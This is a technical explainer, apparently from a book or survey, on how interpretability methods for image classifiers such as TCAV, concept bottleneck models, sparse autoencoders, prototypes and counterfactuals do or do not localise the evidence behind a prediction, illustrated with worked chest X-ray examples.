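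An exact map can still fail to show how a pixel affected the output. Suppose a single unit has *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the map assigns 1.8 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. If the second pixel were black, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3. The second pixel therefore lowered the output by 1.2 but received a score of zero, because it affected only the cosine, which rescales the weights. A metal letter could in principle alter a B-cos classifier's response to the lung in the same way. HiLRP has a similar limitation when it treats attention weights as constants, since a patch gets no credit for directing attention to other patches.

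A developer has to adopt the B-cos design before or during training. B-cosification, a later procedure, converts an existing classifier by training it further, which takes a fraction of the compute needed to train a new one. Vision transformers also have B-cos versions.

### Finer maps from ordinary transformers

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, apply a similar idea to transformers that nobody has redesigned. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the image, multiplied by the layer's input. In the one-number case the layer is *F(x)* = *a(x)* · *x*, and the product rule gives its gradient:

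$$F'(x)=a(x)+a'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the weight the layer applied. The second measures how that weight would shift if the input changed, and in a transformer it can be large and erratic. DAVE keeps only the first term in each layer and multiplies these terms across layers to get an effective weight for every pixel.

On its own, this still produces a visible grid, because the network cuts the image into patches. DAVE therefore makes 50 copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees either way and with a little noise added. It computes the weights for each copy, rotates them back and averages them. Averaging blurs out the grid, which stays fixed while the image turns, but keeps patterns that move with the object. Finally, DAVE multiplies the averaged weights by the image.

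DAVE produces a pixel-level, class-specific map for a standard transformer, using roughly 50 times the computation of a single gradient. Wróbel's group also ran DAVE on B-cos transformers and obtained sharper maps than the networks' own, which are comparatively noisy when the model has no convolutional layers at the start. DAVE's maps are clearer partly because it discards the second term, which would capture a pixel's influence on the weights, and averages away patterns that Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge contribute to the model's overall behaviour.

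## Explanations by concept, example, altered image and text

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three photographs of faces that a classifier sorts by age. All three maps highlight the eyes. The classifier used large irises and round eyes as evidence for the youngest face, and its evidence for the oldest included heavy wrinkles around the eyes, but the maps do not show this difference.

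Other kinds of explanation describe what the model found. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists three alternatives to the map for image classifiers: the influence of a concept, typical examples, and similar images that receive a different answer. Models that produce text can also generate reasons in words. Most of these methods lose the location at an identifiable step of the calculation, and that step determines what must be added to recover it.

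### One number for a concept and a class

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept chosen by the user matters to a class. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 photographs per concept. The image classifier processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

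For each zebra photograph *x*, TCAV then computes how the zebra logit would respond to a small step in that direction. With *a(x)* for the layer's activations and *h<sub>c</sub>* for the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit of class *c*, the sensitivity is

$$S_c(x)=\nabla h_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images that have a positive sensitivity to the concept. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.8.

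TCAV loses location when it adds up the products of the gradient and the concept vector. In a toy layer with one feature map of two cells, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give products of 1.2 for the first cell and −0.8 for the second. Each product belongs to a place in the image, but TCAV adds them to get a single sensitivity of 0.4. It then counts only the sign, so sensitivities of 0.4 and 40 have the same effect on the score. Finally, it takes the share of positive sensitivities over, for example, 100 photographs, so the result no longer concerns any one of them. TCAV is therefore a global explanation, and it is neither local nor localised.

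Even a randomly chosen set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV does not locate features, but users can answer questions with it that they cannot answer with a map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that labels a person as a doctor, where a user might ask whether the concept "woman" mattered. Users can also compare how much several concepts mattered. The concept need not occupy a particular place in the image. In the chest X-ray example, a developer could test whether "taken with a portable machine" matters to "pneumonia", since hospitals often use such machines for patients too ill to move. The machine affects the whole film, so no region of a heatmap would correspond to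 it.

### Finding a concept in the image

It might seem enough to display the products for each cell before TCAV adds them up. The concept vector has a separate entry for every position, however, so such a map would partly reflect where the stripes happened to lie in the user's example photographs. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, remove this dependence by averaging the vector over all positions, which leaves one weight *p<sub>k</sub>* for each feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*. The weighted sum of the feature maps is then a map of the concept:

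$$M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k p_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with concept weights in place of gradients. In the tiny network from the earlier Grad-CAM example, one feature map detected clouding, with a value of 4 at the top left, and the other detected healthy texture, with a value of 2 at the bottom right. If the concept "opacity" has weights of 0.9 and −0.3 for these maps, the concept map is 3.6 at the top left and zero elsewhere.

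No class appears in the formula, so the map is the same for "pneumonia" and "healthy". It shows where the network detected the concept, but a network can detect a concept without using it for the answer. De Santis and colleagues therefore also compute one score per concept, class and image. They apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, which gives each activation a share of the class logit. They then keep the positive shares, weight them by *p<sub>k</sub>* and add them up within the area of the concept map. The scores do not add up to the logit, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

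*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the concept map, cell by cell, by the relevance that LRP assigns to the concept's feature maps, so a cell stays bright only if the network detected the concept there and relied on those activations for the class. Users don't need to collect examples, because the method takes candidate concepts from a list of text attributes and uses a segmentation model to find them in the training images. To merge the maps of several concepts, it weights each concept by the relative drop in the class probability when the concept's region is blanked out, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a weight of about 0.33. The localisation works only for CNNs, and the paper describes localised concept explanations for vision transformers as an open challenge.

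One can also locate a concept by explaining its score with an ordinary attribution method, instead of reading the location from the feature maps. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, apply occlusion, with a black patch of 30 by 30 pixels, to the score of the linear concept classifier. A second version uses gradients, restricted to the activations that matter most for the concept. Like the first Visual-TCAV map, these concept localization maps explain the detection of the concept, not the prediction of the class. They can still reveal that a concept vector is misnamed. In a network trained on faces, for example, the maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general.

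*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes CAVLI, a method that compares the two kinds of evidence directly. Given a photograph of a cow, CAVLI divides the image into segments, finds those most associated with "grassland" and those that contribute most to the answer "cow", and measures how much the two sets overlap. A large overlap suggests that the classifier relies on the pasture to recognise the cow.

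### Separating the concepts inside a relevance map

The methods above need a list of concepts from somewhere. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, starts from the network's own channels, which are its individual feature maps. It runs LRP backwards from the class logit, but when the relevance reaches a chosen layer, it keeps only the part that belongs to a selected set of channels *θ* and sets the rest to zero. LRP's basic rule then sums only over the selected channels:

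$$R_i=\sum_{j\in\theta}\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose that the pneumonia logit is 4 and that, at the chosen layer, a channel that responds to metal letters has a relevance of 2.5 and a channel that responds to clouding has 1.5. CRP produces one map for each channel. If relevance is exactly conserved, the first map sums to 2.5 and the second to 1.5, and adding them gives the ordinary LRP map. The separate maps help when the radiographer has placed the letter over the lung, because an ordinary map can't distinguish the letter from clouding there. Both CRP maps would highlight the lung, but the developer could see that most of the relevance came through the channel for letters.

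A person still has to work out what each channel responds to, and name it, by looking at example images that CRP provides. Achtibat and colleagues select these images by the channel's relevance to the class, because an image can activate a channel strongly without the channel affecting the answer. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary attribution map highlighted mainly the head. CRP assigned channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" to the head, but the most relevant single feature was the dotted pattern on the bird's body. Each concept map takes only about as long to compute as one backward pass.

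CRP works best if each channel stands for one concept. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that networks don't necessarily learn such channels. If the same channel responded to both letters and clouding, CRP would produce a single map for both.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores named concepts and computes its prediction from those scores, so nobody has to search for the concepts afterwards. In the standard design, described in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), the logit for each class is a weighted sum of the concept scores. An X-ray might score 0.9 for "opacity" and 0.1 for "enlarged heart". With weights of 3 and 1, the pneumonia logit is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8. Unlike an attribution map, a CBM lets a radiologist who sees no opacity correct that score to zero and read off the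 new logit, 0.1.

The list of concept scores contains no locations. According to *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), conventional CBMs lose them by pooling the network's features over all positions before computing the scores. The paper's model, SALF-CBM, keeps the grid of features and applies the same weighted sum in every cell (a 1-by-1 convolution), which produces one map per concept. It then pools each map into a single score and computes the class. Its concept layer has no more parameters than that of a conventional CBM.

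Training such maps would normally require people to mark every concept in every image. SALF-CBM instead trains on scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. For each position on a grid, the software draws a red circle around that spot in the training image, and CLIP scores how well the concept's name matches the marked image. The circle focuses CLIP on the area inside it while leaving the rest of the image visible. A 7 by 7 grid requires 49 marked copies of each image, but the software makes them only once, before training.

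Suppose the map for "opacity" has values of 0.8 at the top left, 0.4 at the bottom right and zero in the other two cells. If pooling averages the cells, the concept score is 0.3, and the top left cell supplies two thirds of it. As in CAM, the final calculation can be divided exactly among the cells. This division cannot show which pixels influenced each cell, because the network that computed the features may have mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. The maps also let a user edit a concept in one place, for example by lowering "opacity" only where the metal letter covers the lung.

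Other designs add location at different points. The paper on part-factorized attention lists one that uses boxes from an object detector to stop the model from reporting absent concepts, one that takes its regions from a segmentation model, and one that matches concepts to image patches. Its own model restricts where each concept can get its information. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) learns one typical local feature per concept and uses it to find the region for predicting that concept. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), the model learns maps that match regions marked by people and pools those maps into the concept scores, so location is again part of the calculation.

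A model can use a shortcut even when its list of concepts is correct. Continuous concept scores can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept, a problem known as leakage. For example, a pneumonia classifier could raise its "opacity" score slightly whenever it detects the metal letter, and the final weighted sum would include that increase. A concept map might reveal this, although *CBM-Bench* (2026) warns that high concept accuracy does not imply good localisation.

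### Concepts without a list

Sparse autoencoders find candidate concepts without names or examples. They are small networks trained to rewrite a vector *x* from inside a model as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection:

$$z=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b'$$

The columns of *D* are the patterns, and *z* contains the strength of each one. The function σ and the training keep most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry is called a feature. People or software can name it after looking at images in which it is strong.

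Whether a feature has a location depends on which vector the autoencoder reconstructs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the vectors of single patches in a vision transformer. Applying it to all 196 patches of an image gives each feature 196 values, which form a 14-by-14 map. An autoencoder trained on the class token gives each feature a single value for the whole image. The class token is closer to the prediction, so its features are the most informative about the model's answer, but they have no location.

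Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one autoencoder on each kind of vector and link them. The link is a table of non-negative weights *C*, which predicts the image-level features *z<sub>G</sub>* from the patch-level features after pooling, *z̄<sub>L</sub>*:

$$z_G\approx\max(0,\ C\bar z_L+b)$$

An image-level feature for "street" might receive 0.5 × 2 = 1 from "crosswalk" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from "car". The user can look up the patches in which "crosswalk" was active. However, the table is trained to reproduce the image-level features and does not show how the transformer computed them. It could link "street" to cars only because the two often occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead uses gradients to trace a class-token feature back through the network's own calculation to patch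 features that are both active and influential.

A map of the patches where a feature is active may not show the pixels that activated it, because attention mixes information between patches. To find what activated a feature, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, treat its activation as the output and apply an attribution method to it. One feature seemed to represent an open mouth, but it also needed the eyes and nose to be present, which the map of active patches did not show.

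FaCT builds the autoencoder into the classifier. It uses a B-cos network, in which pixel contributions add up exactly to the output, and replaces the features at a chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so the answer depends entirely on the concepts. Two sums then hold for every image:

$$\text{logit}_c=\sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k,\qquad \text{activation}_k=\sum_i \text{contribution of pixel } i$$

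In one photograph of a school bus, the concept that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues identify as "yellow" contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit, and a pixel-level map shows where the yellow was. Their method uses the same concepts for all classes, so "wheel" can contribute to the logits for both bus and car. The method works for CNNs and vision transformers, and participants in a user study found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

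FaCT can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital that already uses a conventional classifier would have to replace that classifier to use FaCT. Like all B-cos explanations, FaCT's sums leave out a pixel's effect on how the network weights other pixels.

### Prototypes

A radiologist may justify a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow and recalling a similar one in an earlier patient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, to classify in this way. Its prototypes are vectors that each represent a small part of a training image, and the paper uses ten for each class. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network computes a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors and compares each with every prototype. If *d* is the distance between a cell's vector and the prototype, the similarity is

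$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each prototype thus has a similarity map of 49 values. ProtoPNet keeps only the largest value, and a weighted sum of these maxima over all prototypes gives the class score. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with that species' head prototype scored 3.954, compared with 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

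During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a cell in a real photograph, so the explanation can show part of the new bird beside the part of a known bird that it resembles.

Taking the maximum discards most of the similarity map, but the software can still record the location of the cell with the highest similarity. That location is incomplete if the evidence appears in two places. For example, if pneumonia clouds both lungs, with similarities of 3.9 and 3.7, only the 3.9 affects the score, and the explanation marks only that lung.

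Users see a box in the photograph rather than the winning cell itself. To draw the box, ProtoPNet stretches the similarity map to the size of the image and finds the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the highest values. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for these pixels at the 95th percentile, as does *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes the same procedure but gives the threshold as the 90th percentile.

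The percentile largely determines the box's size. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells of the grid, and the top 10 per cent is about five cells. The box must be at least that large even if the match depended on a bird's eye a few pixels wide. If the similarity map has two separate peaks above the threshold, the box also includes everything between them. The stretching also does not account for the receptive field, so the pixels that determined the winning cell's vector may lie outside the box.

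Two later methods replace the stretching. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) applies SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation to the winning similarity and keeps the 2 per cent of pixels that matter most to it. These roughly 1,000 pixels cover about the area of one cell but can lie anywhere in the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) computes the exact receptive field of each cell and gives every pixel the highest similarity among the cells whose fields include it. The result is informative only if the fields are small. In ResNet-50, whose last cells have fields 483 pixels wide, this method would colour the whole image evenly.

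### Whole training images

Chen and colleagues point out that the prototypes in a predecessor of ProtoPNet represented entire images. Such a network compares one vector for the new image with one vector for each prototype, so it has no grid of similarities to show which location best matches a prototype. The explanation is only that the new image looks like another image, and the user has to guess in what respect.

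Nearest-neighbour explanations have the same form but need no special network. The software takes the vector that an ordinary classifier computes just before its last layer, compares it with those of all the training images and displays the closest images. If the classifier is a CNN that averages its feature maps, the averaging removes the features' locations before the comparison. If the retrieved X-ray shows both a clouded lung and a metal letter, the user can't tell which of them made the two X-rays similar.

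Influence functions ask a different question: which training images caused the model to answer as it does? The direct way to find out would be to remove one training image, train the model again and see how its error on the new image changes. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. With *n* training images, *L* for the error and *θ* for the model's parameters, removing training image *z* changes the error on a new image *x* by about

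$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *H* describes the curvature of the average training error. A large positive value means that the model would have done worse on *x* without *z*. Both gradients concern the model's parameters and not the pixels, so the result is one number for each training image. Developers can use it to look for mislabelled training films, for which an attribution map of the new film is little help.

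Either method can show location if one adds an attribution step. The similarity or the influence is a single number that depends on the pixels, so one can apply an attribution method to it as if it were a class score. The resulting map shows which parts of the new film made it resemble the old one, or which pixels the influence depends on. The map has the weaknesses of the attribution method used, and it may differ from an attribution map for the diagnosis.

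### Altered images

A counterfactual image shows how the input would have to differ for the model to change its answer. One way to construct it is to exchange parts of two real images. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with the image to be explained, *I*, and a second image, *I′*, from the class the user wants to compare it with. The software computes both feature grids and replaces some cells of the first with cells of the second:

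$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

Here *f* produces the grid, *P* rearranges the cells of the second image so that any cell can fill any position, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and *a* is 1 where the software exchanges a cell and 0 elsewhere. The software tries each possible exchange, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the other class, and repeats until the answer changes. Two grids of 7 by 7 cells allow 49 × 49 = 2,401 exchanges in the first round.

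The list of exchanged cells, *a*, gives the location of the change. If replacing the top right cell of the X-ray with an empty corner from a healthy film changes "pneumonia" to "healthy", the explanation identifies that corner and shows what the software put there. However, the software edits a grid of features, and there may be no actual image that would produce the edited grid.

The two simplified classifiers from the discussion of occlusion show what the procedure adds. When either the letter or the clouding is enough for the answer "pneumonia", hiding one region at a time has no effect. A counterfactual must replace both, so a complete search would find both. A step-by-step search may have trouble, because the first exchange does not change the score and so does not indicate where to start. When the classifier needs both the letter and the clouding, a single exchange changes the answer,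 and the explanation includes only one of them. A counterfactual therefore shows what would change the decision, but not necessarily everything the decision relied on.

Zhang and colleagues speed up the search by using a segmentation model to exclude cells outside the object. If the object covers 20 cells in each image, only 400 exchanges remain. They also aim to make the result easier to understand, since earlier methods sometimes exchanged pieces of background. But excluding the background is a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts, because a search confined to the lungs can never find a letter in the corner of the image, however much the classifier depends on it.

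The alternative is to have an image generator produce a new version of the whole image. It can show changes that no exchange of cells would produce smoothly, such as a heart that becomes gradually larger. Zhang and colleagues warn that generators can mix features of different classes and produce unpredictable results. The output is a complete image, so the location has to come from a difference map, which subtracts one image from the other:

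$$D_i=|x_i-x^*_i|$$

A generator that redraws the image may slightly alter every pixel. Suppose it changes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels by 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and all other pixels by 0.01. The patch stands out, but it accounts for only 45 per cent of the total difference because the image has 48 times as many pixels outside it as inside. A threshold would remove the faint changes, and restricting the generator to a marked region would prevent them outside that region.

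Neither remedy shows which changes mattered to the classifier. The difference map records what the generator changed, but the classifier's answer may have depended on a faint change in texture that the threshold removes. The developer can find out by restoring the original pixels one region at a time and running the classifier again. A difference spread over the whole image may also be correct if the classifier relied on overall contrast.

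### Reasons in words

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the image into patch vectors, and a further layer converts them into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked why an X-ray shows pneumonia, it generates the reason in the same way as the diagnosis. The patch vectors still have positions when they enter the language model, but the output text includes coordinates only if the model writes them.

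Text can still localise a feature. For example, "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung" gives a coarse location. Text can also express things that a heatmap shows poorly, such as the absence of fluid, a comparison between the two lungs or why a finding matters.

Some models give more precise locations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025, can include the coordinates of boxes and points in its text. OpenAI's o3, released the same year, can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it works on a question and use the result as further input.

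If the model writes a box after its diagnosis, the box cannot have influenced that diagnosis. A crop made beforehand is available to the model when it answers, but so is the full image, and the answer may still depend on something outside the crop. A third option is to compute an attribution map for the text. Each token has a logit, just as a class does, so the methods for class scores apply, but a sentence of twenty tokens then has twenty maps.

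A hospital might instead ask a vision-language model to explain the output of a separate classifier. The text then describes what the vision-language model finds in the film, which need not reflect the classifier's calculation. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limitation in *SketchXplain*, which uses drawings as explanations. Their system predicts concepts such as "jaw drop" from a photograph of a face, computes a Grad-CAM map for each concept and uses the maps to choose which lines of the face to draw. Because the drawing involves steps outside the original classifier, they call it a rationalisation and say that it does not show the classifier's mechanism.

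### What each family is good for

In the table, "with an addition" means that the basic method does not show where a feature is, but one of the steps described above can.

| Family | Output | Location by construction | Question it answers better than a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | a score for each pixel or region | yes | – |
| TCAV | one number per concept and class | with an addition | Does this concept matter to the class in general? |
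| Concept bottleneck model | a list of concept scores | with an addition | Which named findings led to the answer, and what if one is wrong? |
| Sparse autoencoder on patches | a map for each feature | yes | What patterns does the model distinguish? |
| Sparse autoencoder on the class token | one value for each feature | with an addition | Which image-level patterns are present? |
| ProtoPNet | matching parts of two images | yes, one grid cell per prototype | Which known example does this part resemble? |
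| Whole-image prototypes, nearest neighbours | similar training images | with an addition | Which earlier cases does the model treat as similar? |
| Influence functions | a ranking of training images | with an addition | Which training images led to this answer? |
| Region swap | cells to exchange between two images | yes | What would have to be replaced to change the answer? |
| Generated counterfactual | a new version of the image | with an addition | What would the image look like with a different answer? |
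| Text | a reason in words | with an addition, unless the words name a place | What does the finding mean, and what is absent? |

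## What theory says can and cannot be localised

A method that highlights part of every image will do so even when the model's evidence has no particular location. For example, a classifier can learn to rely on an X-ray being too bright, blurred or tinted as a whole. When the evidence is in one part of the image, the method may still highlight another part because of how it computes the map. A better method can correct that error, but it cannot localise evidence that is spread across the whole image.

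### Evidence that fills the whole image

A classifier might learn that films of sicker patients are brighter, perhaps because hospitals use a different machine for them. In the simplest case, its score is the average brightness of the *n* pixels:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

Every pixel then has the same gradient, 1/*n*, so the gradient map is flat. The map is correct, since every pixel counts equally, but it doesn't single out any location.

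Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each pixel *x<sub>i</sub>*/*n* instead, so the map is a copy of the X-ray, brightest over the ribs and the metal letter. These values correctly show how much each pixel raises the score above that of a black image, but a user would probably conclude that the model uses the ribs. If the baseline is the same film at a lower exposure, with every pixel darker by 0.2, each pixel receives 0.2/*n* and the map is flat again. A colour cast works in the same way, except that the average covers only one colour channel.

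Comparisons between regions have a similar problem. A classifier that subtracts the average brightness of the left half of the film from that of the right half has a gradient of +2/*n* everywhere on the right and −2/*n* everywhere on the left. The signs show how each half enters the calculation, but the evidence is the difference in brightness between the halves. If the software takes absolute values, this map is flat too, and users can't distinguish it from the map for average brightness. If a classifier uses the width of the heart relative to the chest, a map can highlight the edges of both but can't show that the ratio of the widths mattered.

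A gradient map for "blurred" can highlight the evidence against blur. If the score for "blurred" falls as the squared differences between neighbouring pixels grow, the gradient is largest at any remaining sharp edges.

### Evidence in several places at once

In the earlier example, either the metal letter or the clouded lung was enough for the answer "pneumonia". Occlusion gave both regions zero, and Shapley values gave each half. Both results are correct, but neither shows that at least one of the regions must remain for the answer to stay "pneumonia", because a map with one number per region cannot express a fact about the pair.

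The same calculation applies to textures. If any one of *k* patches is enough, a patch raises the score only when it is the first of the *k* to appear. This happens in 1/*k* of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/*k*. In a photograph of a cow where grass fills 100 of the 196 patches and any one of them is enough for the answer "cow", each grass patch receives 0.01, and the map can at best show how far the grass extends. Occlusion gives every grass patch zero because the answer changes only if all 100 are hidden.

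### Evidence from something missing

A radiologist may rule out a diagnosis because the film shows no fluid around the lungs. Classifiers can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative weight on the concept and another source of positive activation.

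For example, suppose the pneumonia logit is 3 × opacity − 2 × fluid. A film with an opacity of 1 and no fluid has a logit of 3. The absence of fluid matters, because a fluid value of 1 would have lowered the logit to 1. But gradient × input attributes the whole logit to the opacity and nothing to the fluid, and the film has no fluid for a map to highlight.

Hesse and colleagues argue that absent features matter most when classes look alike. A classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly because the dog lacks the features of a Sussex spaniel. They compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds and look for negative values, which could fall on the spaniel's snout. They caution that noise can also produce negative values. Because the method locates the feature in a photograph of a different dog, the result is not a localised explanation of the setter's photograph.

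A suitable baseline can sometimes give an absent feature a location in the original image. If integrated gradients start from a film with no opacity and a fluid value of 1, the fluid receives an attribution of (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2, and the map can show it where the fluid would have been. This works only if the absent feature has an expected place. Fluid usually collects at the base of the lung, but a missing tumour could have been almost anywhere.

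### Evidence with a scale

Textures have a characteristic size even when they have no particular location. One could describe an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and attribute the score to those waves. Because each wave covers the whole image, the result would show how fine the relevant detail is but not where it is.

A wavelet transform keeps some information about both scale and position. In its simplest form, it replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference, then does the same to the averages. The row 9, 7, 3, 5 has averages of 8 and 4 and half-differences of 1 and −1. The next round turns 8 and 4 into an average of 6 and a half-difference of 2. The four coefficients 6, 2, 1 and −1 contain the same information as the original row, and each half-difference belongs to a particular scale and position.

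*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes gradients for these coefficients instead of the pixels. With *z* for the coefficients, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z}=\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}$$

For the classifier that uses average brightness, only the overall average has a non-zero gradient, because raising any half-difference brightens some pixels and darkens others by the same total. The flat pixel map therefore reduces to a single non-zero coefficient, which shows that the classifier's evidence is overall brightness.

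*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) describes the wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), which needs no gradients. WCAM masks different combinations of wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the image each time and runs the classifier on the result. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies it to a classifier that looks for solar panels in aerial photographs. In one photograph, both a panel and a swimming pool were important to the classifier. The panel mattered at three scales, but the pool only at 4 to 8 pixels, or roughly half a metre on the ground. A pixel map would have shown two bright spots, but not the scales at which each mattered.

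Wavelets do not solve the problem of missing evidence. In a blurred film, the fine coefficients that would count against "blurred" are close to zero, so masking them changes almost nothing.

### Cells and the pixels beneath them

Even when the evidence has a clear location, a map can show it in the wrong place. Class activation maps rely on the assumption that each cell of a feature map describes the pixels at the corresponding position in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that this is not guaranteed, because receptive fields are so large.

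The assumption is often reasonable, since the centre of a receptive field has the most influence. For 20 layers of 3-by-3 filters with equal weights, Luo and colleagues' formula gives a bell curve of influence with a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, while the full field is 41 pixels wide. About 95 per cent of the influence along each axis falls within the central 15 pixels. But filters that move two positions at a time widen the curve, and Luo and colleagues found that training can widen it too.

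Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which the mismatch between feature-map cells and image pixels can be measured. They trained a CNN but fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps to the class scores. The top 5 rows still depend on pixels well below them, so only the bottom 24 per cent of the image has no influence on the scores. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, correctly gave zero to the nine unused rows. When the software enlarged the map to the size of the image, those rows covered the bottom 61 per cent, including a broad band that the network did use.

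Grad-CAM made the opposite error and highlighted pixels that could not affect the score. It uses one weight for a whole feature map, even if later layers treat the cells differently. For example, a feature map might have an activation of 4 in both its top and bottom cells, with gradients of 1 and 0 because the classifier uses only the top one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.5, then gives both cells a score of 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens on average in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, wherever the image activates those filters. In their trained network, the highlights in the unused part of the image were about 0.2 times as strong as the whole map, with strength measured as the square root of the sum of squared scores.

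This error cannot arise at the last feature maps of a network such as ResNet-50. The network averages each map before computing the class scores, so all cells of a map have the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing.

### Whole-image information in background patches

In vision transformers, a vector can completely lose its link to its patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a family of transformers that Meta trained on unlabelled images. In the largest model, about 2 per cent of the patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others, and most of these came from patches in uniform background areas.

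To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet's group trained linear classifiers on one patch vector per image. The classifiers identified the patch's position in 41.7 per cent of cases from an ordinary vector, but in only 22.8 per cent from a long one. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1 per cent accuracy from a long vector, compared with 17.1 per cent from an ordinary one. The network seems to store information about the whole image in patches that have little content of their own. A map of where the patch vectors contain "airliner" could therefore highlight empty sky.

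Darcet and colleagues gave the network a few extra vectors, called registers, which belong to no patch. Training with registers eliminated the unusually long patch vectors. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

However, a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that in the largest DINOv2 models with registers, the class token takes its information mainly from the registers. The usual attention map shows only the patches. In one example, the output computed from the patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost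 perfectly, so those models' attention maps are less suspect.

Registers also only partly solve the original problem. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found that the patch vector most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object in 42.7 per cent of images for a standard transformer and 41.5 per cent for one with registers. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, whereas hiding the least similar ones reduced it sharply. A map of this similarity would therefore rank the patches in nearly the reverse order of their importance to accuracy.

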